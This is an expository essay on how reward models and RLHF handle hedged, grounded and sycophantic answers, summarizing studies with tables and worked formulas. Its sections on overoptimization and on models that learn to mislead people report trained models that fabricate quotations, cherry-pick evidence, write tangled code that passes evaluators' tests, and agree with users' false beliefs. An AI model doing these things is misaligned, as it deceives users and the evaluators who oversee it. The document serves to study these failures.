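Readers also treat plain statements as confident ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and just as often when it was plain. When the opening expressed uncertainty, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Removing expressions of certainty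 from a model's answers would therefore leave readers about as trusting as before.

A better remedy has to raise the score of hedged answers only where doubt is justified. If every hedge earned a bonus, readers would soon learn to ignore hedges. Hedges are very useful when they mark the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In a 50-round version of the game with full answers and feedback, people chose correctly 97% of the time when the wording matched the answers' accuracy.

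Zhou and colleagues then put mismatches into the first 20 rounds for two other groups. When five wrong answers came with strengtheners, people chose correctly 76% of the time in the mismatched rounds and only 86% in the later, accurate ones. When five right answers came with weakeners, the figures were 66% and 98%. Needless doubt lowered accuracy more at first, but people recovered from it completely. These effect sizes are rough, because each group had only about 25 people and the task was low-stakes trivia.

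Zhou and colleagues suggested teaching annotators about the bias and adding more varied expressions of doubt to the training data. Developers could also swap the labels on some comparisons, but the researchers warned that this might introduce new, unnoticed biases.

### Reward models

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on those four datasets. They gave it the question "What is the capital of X?" with a response that contained only an opening, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

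By the preference formula given earlier, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean that the plain one is preferred 99.7% of the time. The raters' preference for plain openings was far weaker. But the responses contained no answer, so the reward model had little to score except the opening. In a real comparison, the content would count as well.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a cleaner test by keeping the answer fixed. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer is known to be better, and added a prompt explaining a 0-to-10 confidence scale. They then made two copies of each answer, one ending with a confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy more reward, whether the answer was the better or the worse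 one of its pair. When the better answer had the low confidence score and the worse answer had the high one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

High confidence is arguably a virtue in a good answer but isn't one in a bad answer, so the second result is more damaging.

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs for use with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first retrains the reward model on four copies of each pair, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one:

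loss = −log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high)).

Here R is the reward model's score, and σ converts a difference between scores into a probability, as in the preference formula.

The second repair leaves the reward model alone. Software removes the confidence score from the policy's output, obtains a reward r for what remains, and compares it with a running average m of recent rewards. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy receives

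r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5).

If the running average is 1.0, an answer with a reward of 1.5 gets a total of 1.9 when the policy states 90% confidence and 1.1 when it states 10%. An answer with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.1 when the policy states 90% and 0.9 when it states 10%.

The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) of Llama3-8B, a small open model, when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

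| Test | Ordinary PPO | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Object counting | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Both repairs reduced the error on every test, and accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of ordinary PPO. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, barely changed. But the repaired models were still badly overconfident on tests where they did poorly. The repairs made little difference on school mathematics, where the models got only 10% to 12% of the answers right.

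A low calibration error doesn't make stated confidence informative, so Leng and colleagues also measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance level is 0.5. On CommonsenseQA, the adjusted reward cut the calibration error by almost three-quarters but left the AUC at 0.58. On SciQ, the AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 with the retrained reward model and to 0.59 with the adjusted reward. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from moving overall confidence closer to the model's success rate.

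It is also uncertain how much of the overconfidence was caused by the reward models' bias. On four of these six direct-answer tests, the model trained with ordinary PPO and the biased reward model had a lower calibration error than the starting model.

Neither repair uses any information about which answers are right, which is the bigger limitation for training on groundedness. The first treats the answer that won its comparison as the one that deserves confidence, and the second does the same for any answer with an above-average reward. If a reward model scored the flat yes highly, the adjusted reward would be higher when the policy stated it with 90% confidence. The reward in Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment avoided this problem because it depended on what had happened in the cells.

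### Newer reward models

The reward models in those experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since built much better ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bias After Another* that newer models still penalise expressions of doubt. They tested four, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, along with the OpenAssistant model from Zhou and colleagues' study.

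Each reward model scored answers in two forms, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." Fein and colleagues argue that a sound reward model should rank unhedged right answers first, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and unhedged wrong answers. The table shows how often the hedged wrong answer scored higher than the unhedged wrong one, before and after a correction they devised.

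| Reward model | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (academic subjects) | PlausibleQA (plausible wrong options) | BIG-bench (mixed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 26.7% → 46.0% | 37.6% → 48.9% | 31.2% → 43.6% | 38.9% → 46.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% → 52.1% | 2.9% → 82.9% | 6.0% → 49.6% | 10.3% → 54.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% → 65.8% | 6.1% → 69.7% | 23.9% → 59.7% | 16.8% → 60.6% |
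| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% → 57.2% | 28.3% → 80.4% | 62.6% → 76.6% | 8.5% → 64.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% → 60.2% | 2.4% → 47.1% | 8.3% → 76.0% | 10.0% → 55.7% |

Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest-ranked model on the leaderboard, gave the unhedged wrong answer more reward in over 99% of the mathematics comparisons. The one exception to the general pattern was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time. It did so only 5.6% of the time in mathematics, so a developer can't assume that a bias measured on one subject holds for another.

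The OpenAssistant model, which had heavily penalized bare hedged openings, shows the mildest bias here on three of the four tests. But it scored 26.4% on RewardBench 2, while the newer models scored between 70% and 89%, so its preferences may be closer to 50% only because it is poor at distinguishing between answers of any kind.

The reward models also penalised hedging in right answers. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged right answer above the unhedged wrong one only 46.3% of the time.

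The correction works inside the reward model and needs no retraining. A reward model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain answers with the same content, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents hedging. For any new answer with the list h, they remove the part that lies along that direction,

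h − (p · h)p,

and let the last layer score what remains.

After the correction, hedging a right answer no longer reduced accuracy much. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on MMLU with hedged right answers rose from 46.3% to 73.0%. On RewardBench 2, the four newer models stayed within 0.6 points of their original accuracy, while the OpenAssistant model lost 2.2 points.

The correction has a drawback when the reward model already ranks the right answer first. On mathematics questions where Skywork-Llama-8B had done so, it originally scored the plain version of the answer above the hedged version every time. After the correction it did so only 59.9% of the time, so adding needless doubt to a right answer would raise the reward in about four cases out of ten. Across the newer models and all four tests, the preference for plain right answers fell from 85–100% to 55–77%.

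The credit the corrected models give for doubt depends partly on whether they identified the right answer. On PlausibleQA, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain form of the right answer 74.3% of the time when it had identified that answer correctly and 23.1% of the time when it hadn't. The difference was smaller in mathematics, at 59.9% and 50.8%.

Fein and colleagues tried a similar correction on answers labeled with low, medium or high confidence. They measured the correlation between the confidence label a reward model preferred and the model's own accuracy. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 when they removed the whole direction and stayed at 0.35 when they removed half. In a reward model that already uses confidence sensibly, the direction apparently carries useful information as well as bias.

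Correcting a reward model's bias can create the opposite bias, as happened with answer length. Older reward models favored long answers, so developers trained newer ones on data meant to remove that preference. AllenAI-Llama-8B now picks the right answer over a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the right answer is concise, but only 56.2% when it is padded. A developer who overcorrects for low scores on hedged answers could similarly end up with a reward model that penalizes direct ones.

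Agreement with the user was harder to correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction couldn't reduce this without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other trade-offs. Hedging may be easier to correct because it consists largely of a few recognizable phrases.

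### Judging with the source in view

In the hedging tests, the reward models had only a question and an answer. A judge of groundedness also has documents, which should make confident wording matter less. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement on the benchmark ContextualJudgeBench (Xu and colleagues, 2025). Each item contains a question or summary request, source text and two responses, and the judge has to score the better response higher.

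Most of the judges were ordinary language models, whose score for a response was the sum of the log-probabilities they assigned to its tokens. Every extra token lowers the sum, so short responses have an advantage. Skywork-Reward-8B, an earlier relative of the Skywork models above, produces a reward directly. The last two columns show Ministral-8B, a small open model, before and after tuning on comparisons that involve source text. Chance is 50% throughout.

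| What decides the comparison | Untuned open models | Skywork-Reward-8B | Ministral-8B | Ministral-8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, questions | 66–78% | 66% | 74% | 80% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 46–59% | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| Completeness, questions | 24–40% | 50% | 28% | 50% |
| Completeness, summaries | 30–49% | 46% | 38% | 45% |
| Conciseness, questions | 79–92% | 37% | 82% | 96% |
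| Conciseness, summaries | 63–93% | 39% | 77% | 85% |
| Answering when the source allows it | 74–93% | 70% | 74% | 93% |
| Refusing when it doesn't | 20–36% | 2% | 30% | 78% |
| Overall | 54–62% | 46% | 57% | 73% |

When the source didn't contain the answer, the untuned open models preferred an attempted answer to a justified refusal in 64% to 80% of cases. Skywork-Reward-8B did so in 98%. The models were reasonably good at judging the faithfulness of answers to questions, but close to chance at judging summaries.

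Franzone and colleagues link the weak refusal scores to the open models' preference for short responses. That can't be the whole explanation, because Skywork-Reward-8B usually chose the less concise response in comparisons that tested conciseness, yet it rejected justified refusals even more often.

Preferring attempted answers is slightly different from preferring confident wording, though. "The provided context is insufficient to answer this question" is a firm statement, so a judge that marks it down is penalizing the lack of an answer, much as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study penalized refusals more than factual errors. ContextualJudgeBench doesn't vary how firmly the responses are worded, so it can't establish how much a judge that has the source penalizes hedging.

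Franzone and colleagues tuned the judges with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Ministral-8B's accuracy on justified refusals rose by 48 points. It also got better at choosing an answer when the source contained one, so the tuning hadn't simply made it favour refusals. Its gains on faithfulness were small or nonexistent. Each category has only about 50 comparisons, so the rise from 74% to 80% is a difference of about three comparisons.

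They also built a legal counterpart, LegalRewardBench, from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with ten passages, which either included or omitted the one that supported the answer. Four language models wrote responses, and another model labeled them. Of the resulting 1,220 comparisons, 957 depend on whether the response should have attempted an answer and only 169 on faithfulness. Four model judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a response attempted an answer (a kappa of 0.998) and much less on whether it was faithful (0.379). The second figure is low partly because most responses were fully supported, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

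| Training comparisons | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| LegalRewardBench | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Both | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Both, with legal responses matched for length | 81.4% | 84.9% |

General comparisons helped more than legal ones on this legal test. The original legal comparisons were flawed because a response's length revealed whether it was a refusal or an attempted answer. Where refusing was right, refusals averaged 12 tokens and attempted answers averaged 104. Franzone and colleagues had the refusals and weaker responses rewritten to resemble good answers in length and structure, and this accounts for most of Ministral-8B's 25.6-point gain. The test also contained rewritten responses, so some of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with their style.

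Tuning also improved Ministral-8B's accuracy on American law, but unevenly. Its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7% on bar exam questions, a difference of five questions out of 117, and from 54.2% to 70.4% on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes. Before tuning, it picked "yes" almost every time, even when given the statute, so it got every question right when the correct answer was "yes" but only 0.3% when it was "no". Tuning raised its accuracy on the "no" questions to 74.2% and lowered it on the "yes" questions to 60.7%.

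## What does training on such judgements do to a model?

If raters slightly prefer assertive answers, a model trained on their choices can become much more assertive. Training keeps making the higher-scoring answer more likely until the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward, so the shift isn't proportional to the raters' preference.

### How a small bias grows

Let π0(y) be the starting model's probability of writing answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the weight on the KL penalty. The policy with the highest average reward, minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model, is

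π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The sign ∝ means the values on the right still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A smaller β makes these factors more unequal.

Suppose the starting model has only two answers to the question about strokes. With probability 0.6 it writes the hedged report, which the source supports, and with probability 0.4 it writes the unsupported flat yes. The reward model gives the hedged report 1.0 and the flat yes 1.2. By the preference formula, this gap means raters would pick the flat yes 55% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of the flat yes by e^(0.2/β).

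| Weight on the KL penalty (β) | Odds multiplied by | Share of flat yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 40% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 2.72 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 97% |

At β = 0.1, the average reward rises from 1.08 to 1.17, while the share of unsupported answers more than doubles. A developer who watched only the reward would see a modest improvement.

Picking the highest-scoring of several answers, as GopherCite and WebGPT did, can also amplify a bias. In this example, the flat yes wins whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 87% of the time with four candidates and 98% with eight. Even a score gap of 0.001 would give the same result.

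The outcome also depends on what else the starting model can write. The two scores are consistent with a reward that gives 0.8 for any answer, plus 0.2 for support and 0.4 for firm wording. The plain report, being both supported and firm, would then earn 1.4. If the starting model wrote the plain report 10% of the time, the hedged report 50% and the flat yes 40%, training at β = 0.1 would raise the plain report to 61% and lower the flat yes to 33%. The bias does the most harm on questions where the model can't write an answer that is both firm and supported.

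The formula assumes that the reward model stays fixed, that the policy can take any distribution on each question separately, and that training reaches the optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that algorithms such as PPO only approximate this optimum, even when they run close to convergence on a flexible enough model. GopherCite trained for 520 steps and may have stopped well short of convergence. Values of β from different systems aren't comparable, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

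Shapira and colleagues used the formula to work out when training makes any given behavior more common. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that show the behavior. Let m1 be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, m0 the average over the others, and m the average over all of them. Training changes the share by

p(1 − p)(m1 − m0) / m.

In the two-answer example, this comes to 43 points, from 40% to 83%. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model almost never shows the behavior, so if the flat yes had started at 1%, training at β = 0.1 would have raised it only to about 7%.

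Because the condition compares averages of exponentials, a few greatly overrated answers can matter more than the typical ones. Suppose the hedged report always scores 1.0, while unsupported answers score 0.9 except for one in twenty that scores 1.5. The unsupported answers average 0.93, so the reward model appears to favour the hedged report. With β = 1, training lowers the share of unsupported answers from 40% to 39%, so a developer who tested the reward model with training this light would find nothing wrong. With β = 0.1, training raises the share to 84%, and nearly all of those answers are the overrated ones.

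### When a KL penalty fails

In the two-answer example, training fails despite a KL penalty because the error in the reward is systematic. Rare but enormous errors can cause a different kind of failure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

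For example, the starting model might write a particular nonsense answer once in a million times, and the reward model might overrate it by 1,000 points. If training raises its frequency to one in a thousand, the average reward goes up by one point, though the answers are no better. The KL divergence is only about 0.006 because 99.9% of the output hasn't changed, so the penalty is negligible.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed, meaning that mistakes become rare very quickly as they get larger, loosening the penalty can lead to arbitrarily useful policies. The reward models they examined in 2024 looked light-tailed. That is reassuring about nonsense answers, but a reward model whose errors are all small can still consistently favor unsupported answers, as in the worked example.

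Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with GPT-3-era models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labeled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

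The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' reward kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the gold reward:

- picking the best of n answers: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the improvement falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results for up to 1,000 candidates per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The decline came later and was milder with larger reward models and with more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

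A KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward a policy reached at a given distance. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. Removing the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

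Random noise alone wouldn't produce such a fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise by half of every gain in the smaller model's score and would never drop. At least some of the errors must therefore have been of a different kind.

The experiment can miss ungrounded answers that raters like. The gold model was trained on people's preferences, so a falling gold reward means the policy has drifted away from what raters seem to like. If raters like the flat yes, a policy that learns to write it would look like a success. Detecting this problem requires questions with known answers and real people to judge the responses.

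### Persuasive wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They distinguished three rewards. Correctness is what the developer wants. Human approval is whether an evaluator with limited time accepts the output. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for human approval, and is the only one that training raises directly.

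The experiment used two tasks with known right answers. In QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, each question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it had to write a program that passed every hidden test, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

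For QuALITY, they trained two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments about such passages. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, a pilot study found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude rule matched human verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (0.63).

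The policies, trained with PPO, were Llama-2-7B for answering questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for writing programs. Thirty-five people with experience in reading tasks, many of them teachers, writers or students, had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. For each task, evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

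| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong outputs | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. They also seem to have become more doubtful of right answers, because overall approval rose by only 6 to 9 points. If about half the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in approval of wrong ones would alone have raised overall approval by about 12 points.

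Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, and carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

Wen and colleagues read the outputs to see what had changed. The QuALITY model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before training, it sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending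 the other, which made the flaw in its argument easy to notice. After training, it defended one option throughout, and its logical flaws were harder to spot.

The trained model wrote code with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the hidden tests but passed all of the evaluator's tests.

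In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness itself. Correctness went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after the main runs. This suggests that the difference came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. On QuALITY, however, nothing in the correctness reward encouraged good explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure about the answers.

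### Could the reward models read the passage?

The evaluators had the passage, but the reward models scored answers without it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) established this from the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The task-specific reward model did not receive the passage even while it was being trained on human verdicts. Wen and colleagues' list of training inputs includes the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage.

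The policy didn't have much of the passage either, because the code cut each one to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 89% of them no longer contained enough to settle the question. When they reran the training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time. A model that has only the opening of a story can quote the rest only by making it up, and a reward model without the story can't penalize it for doing so.

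Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, and had the policy reason before choosing. They also rewrote the prompts to describe a check that marks whether each quotation matches the story. Accuracy had stayed around 50% in the original experiment, but this time it rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test doesn't quite support that. When they removed the full passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They conclude that reward hacking had disappeared, but by the broader definition given earlier, a policy is still reward hacking if its reward rises while its accuracy stays flat. The test does show that the full passages accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

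The control run's result is also unexplained. Rewarding correctness raised correctness, so if that run used the same shortened passages, learning was still possible with them. Perhaps the answer options or the openings of the stories contained enough clues for a modest improvement.

In a reply printed in a longer version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they left the passage out deliberately. They built a reward with that weakness because, they argue, real raters can't read a long document for every answer. They also say that many developers still have to shorten long inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that earlier experiments with uninformed judges gave those judges some help, such as verified quotations or an opposing debater.

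Both sides have a point, and the disagreement matters for training on groundedness. The QuALITY result is weak evidence about reward models that can compare an answer with its source, but much better evidence about those that can't. GopherCite's raters and reward model were in between, because they had a genuine quotation, which rules out invented evidence but not cherry-picking.

This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if that explained most of the effect.

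Their rerun covers only the general reward, appears to rest on very few training runs because each took about three days on eight processors, and had no human evaluators. We therefore don't know whether people would find the retrained model's remaining wrong answers more convincing than before. Neither experiment shows what happens with models much larger than 8 billion parameters, or with evaluators who have an hour instead of three minutes, though most people need about a quarter of an hour just to read five thousand tokens. Chandna and colleagues do accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has already happened in products trained on their users' ratings.

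### Biases in newer work

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward.

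Picking the best of more candidates made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored sycophancy, and less sycophantic on the others. So more optimization makes a model more truthful where the reward favors corrections. But a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its starting version, even though the reward favored the truth on most prompts.

The bias may come partly from the raters' own opinions, since people who share a misconception will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as on Chatbot Arena, but they haven't tested this.

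Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that keeps training from making the behavior more common. It subtracts β·log(m1/m0), when that number is positive, from the reward of every answer that shows the behavior. In the two-answer example the correction is exactly 0.2, and it returns the flat yes to 40%. It removes none of the unsupported answers that the starting model already wrote. It also depends on a detector for the behavior, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues proved that the correction is optimal under their assumptions but didn't test it.

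*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that, unlike tuned models, models that have only been pretrained almost never follow misleading cues in a prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. It also found that tuning made the internal signal associated with following these cues three to five times stronger. This comparison doesn't by itself separate the effect of preference training from that of the other tuning stages.

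In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) explain theoretically how a model trained with DPO comes to rely on features that merely accompany the preferred answers, such as length or agreement with the user. They also prove that a remedy they call tie training works under their assumptions. Their analysis covers log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a scaling term. Large networks learn their own features, so the proof suggests what may happen in them but doesn't guarantee it.

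Developers can reduce some of these biases during training. *BA-DPO* (2026) adjusts DPO to correct for a bias that all the raters share towards some attribute of the answers. The developer has to name that attribute in advance. When the researchers planted biases in the comparisons, the method removed 81% to 95% of the unwanted shift. On comparisons by real annotators, it removed about half of the extra length that ordinary DPO produced, with no loss in judged quality. Length is easy to count, but to correct a bias towards unsupported answers in the same way, a developer would first need a reliable method of checking each answer against its source.

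## How can software that checks claims against sources supply the reward?

Developers can reward support directly by using a checker to compare the answer with its source. Software splits the answer into sentences or smaller claims and pairs each one with passages from the source. The checker estimates whether the passages support it, and a formula combines the estimates into a reward. The formula matters as much as the checker, because one formula can reward an answer that another would penalize.

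### How a checker works

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small checker (770 million parameters) that takes one sentence and one document and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as support. When there are several documents, the highest score is used, so one supporting document is enough.

A single sentence can be hard to check. In one example, a summary of a broadcast interview says that some airlines blame weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the transcript, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor. Most of the sentence is right, and the checker has to combine remarks by two speakers to find the mistake.

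The researchers had GPT-4 write training examples to teach this skill. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish the fact only when read together, and then a document containing both. Removing one of the two sentences produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim, so the checker couldn't learn to rely on shared vocabulary.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. Across ten datasets, the small checker scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%, but running the whole test cost $0.24 with the small checker and $107 with GPT-4. The price matters because reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every sampled answer. Both checkers scored only about 59% on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts.

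Splitting sentences into single facts before checking them made little difference. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered the small checker's by 1.4, and it multiplied the cost by two to four.

These results are from 2024, and the test data were unreliable. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) compared 13 checkers on examples from 14 benchmarks and found that about 16% of the examples were ambiguous or wrongly labeled, enough to change the ranking of the checkers. They also found that small checkers were still weak at verifying claims that require complex reasoning. Leung and colleagues (2026) found that the citation judges they tested were unreliable too, so developers still can't assume a checker's verdict is correct.

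### One unsupported sentence out of five

Suppose the policy answers the question about the drug and strokes in five sentences:

1. The researchers gave the drug to 120 patients.
2. Their blood pressure fell.
3. The drop was 4 mmHg.
4. Nobody measured strokes.
5. The drug will still prevent some, because it lowers blood pressure.

The trial report supports the first four sentences. The answer gets 0.8 if the reward is the share of supported sentences, and 0 if the reward is all-or-nothing. The table shows each answer's advantage when this answer is in a GRPO group with three other five-sentence answers.

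| Supported sentences | Share supported | Advantage | All-or-nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | +1.26 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 (the answer above) | 0.8 | +0.63 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.63 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.26 | 0 | −0.58 |

GRPO applies an answer's advantage to all of its tokens. The first reward therefore makes the claim about preventing strokes more likely, because the other four sentences in the answer are supported. The second reward makes those four sentences less likely along with the unsupported one, and gives this answer the same negative advantage as the one with a single supported sentence. When no answer in a group is fully supported, they all get 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question.

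The policy can score 1 under either reward by dropping the fifth sentence. If it keeps that sentence and adds five more facts from the report, the share rises to 0.9, but the all-or-nothing reward doesn't change. A one-sentence answer giving the number of patients would also score 1 under both.

Rewarding each sentence separately avoids some of this. The tokens of the first four sentences might get +1 and those of the fifth −1, so training discourages only the unsupported claim. The checker then has to be right about individual sentences, and the developer has to stop the policy from collecting extra reward by adding obvious statements.

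Checker errors affect these rewards differently. Take a checker that accepts 90% of supported sentences and 30% of unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, a bit better than the 2024 average. If it makes its errors independently, the average rewards are:

| Answer | Share accepted | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, supported | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Five sentences, all supported | 0.90 | 0.59 |
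| Ten sentences, all supported | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Five sentences, one unsupported | 0.78 | 0.20 |

When the reward is the share of supported sentences, the checker's errors narrow the gap between a clean five-sentence answer and one with a single unsupported sentence from 0.20 to 0.12. When the reward is all-or-nothing, the errors also strongly favor short answers, since every extra sentence is another chance of a false alarm. Using each sentence's best score across several documents has the opposite effect, letting more unsupported sentences pass. If an unsupported sentence has a 10% chance of passing against each document, its chance of passing rises to 41% with five documents.

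Real checkers' errors aren't independent, though. Like human raters, checkers have consistent biases, and a policy can learn to produce the unsupported claims they accept.

### Entailment as a reward for summaries

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this kind of training. Its checker was an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The policy wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, the task on which Maynez and colleagues had found many unsupported claims in 2020. Both models had 11 billion parameters.

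If e is the estimated probability that the article entails the finished summary, the policy received

(1 − α) · log e

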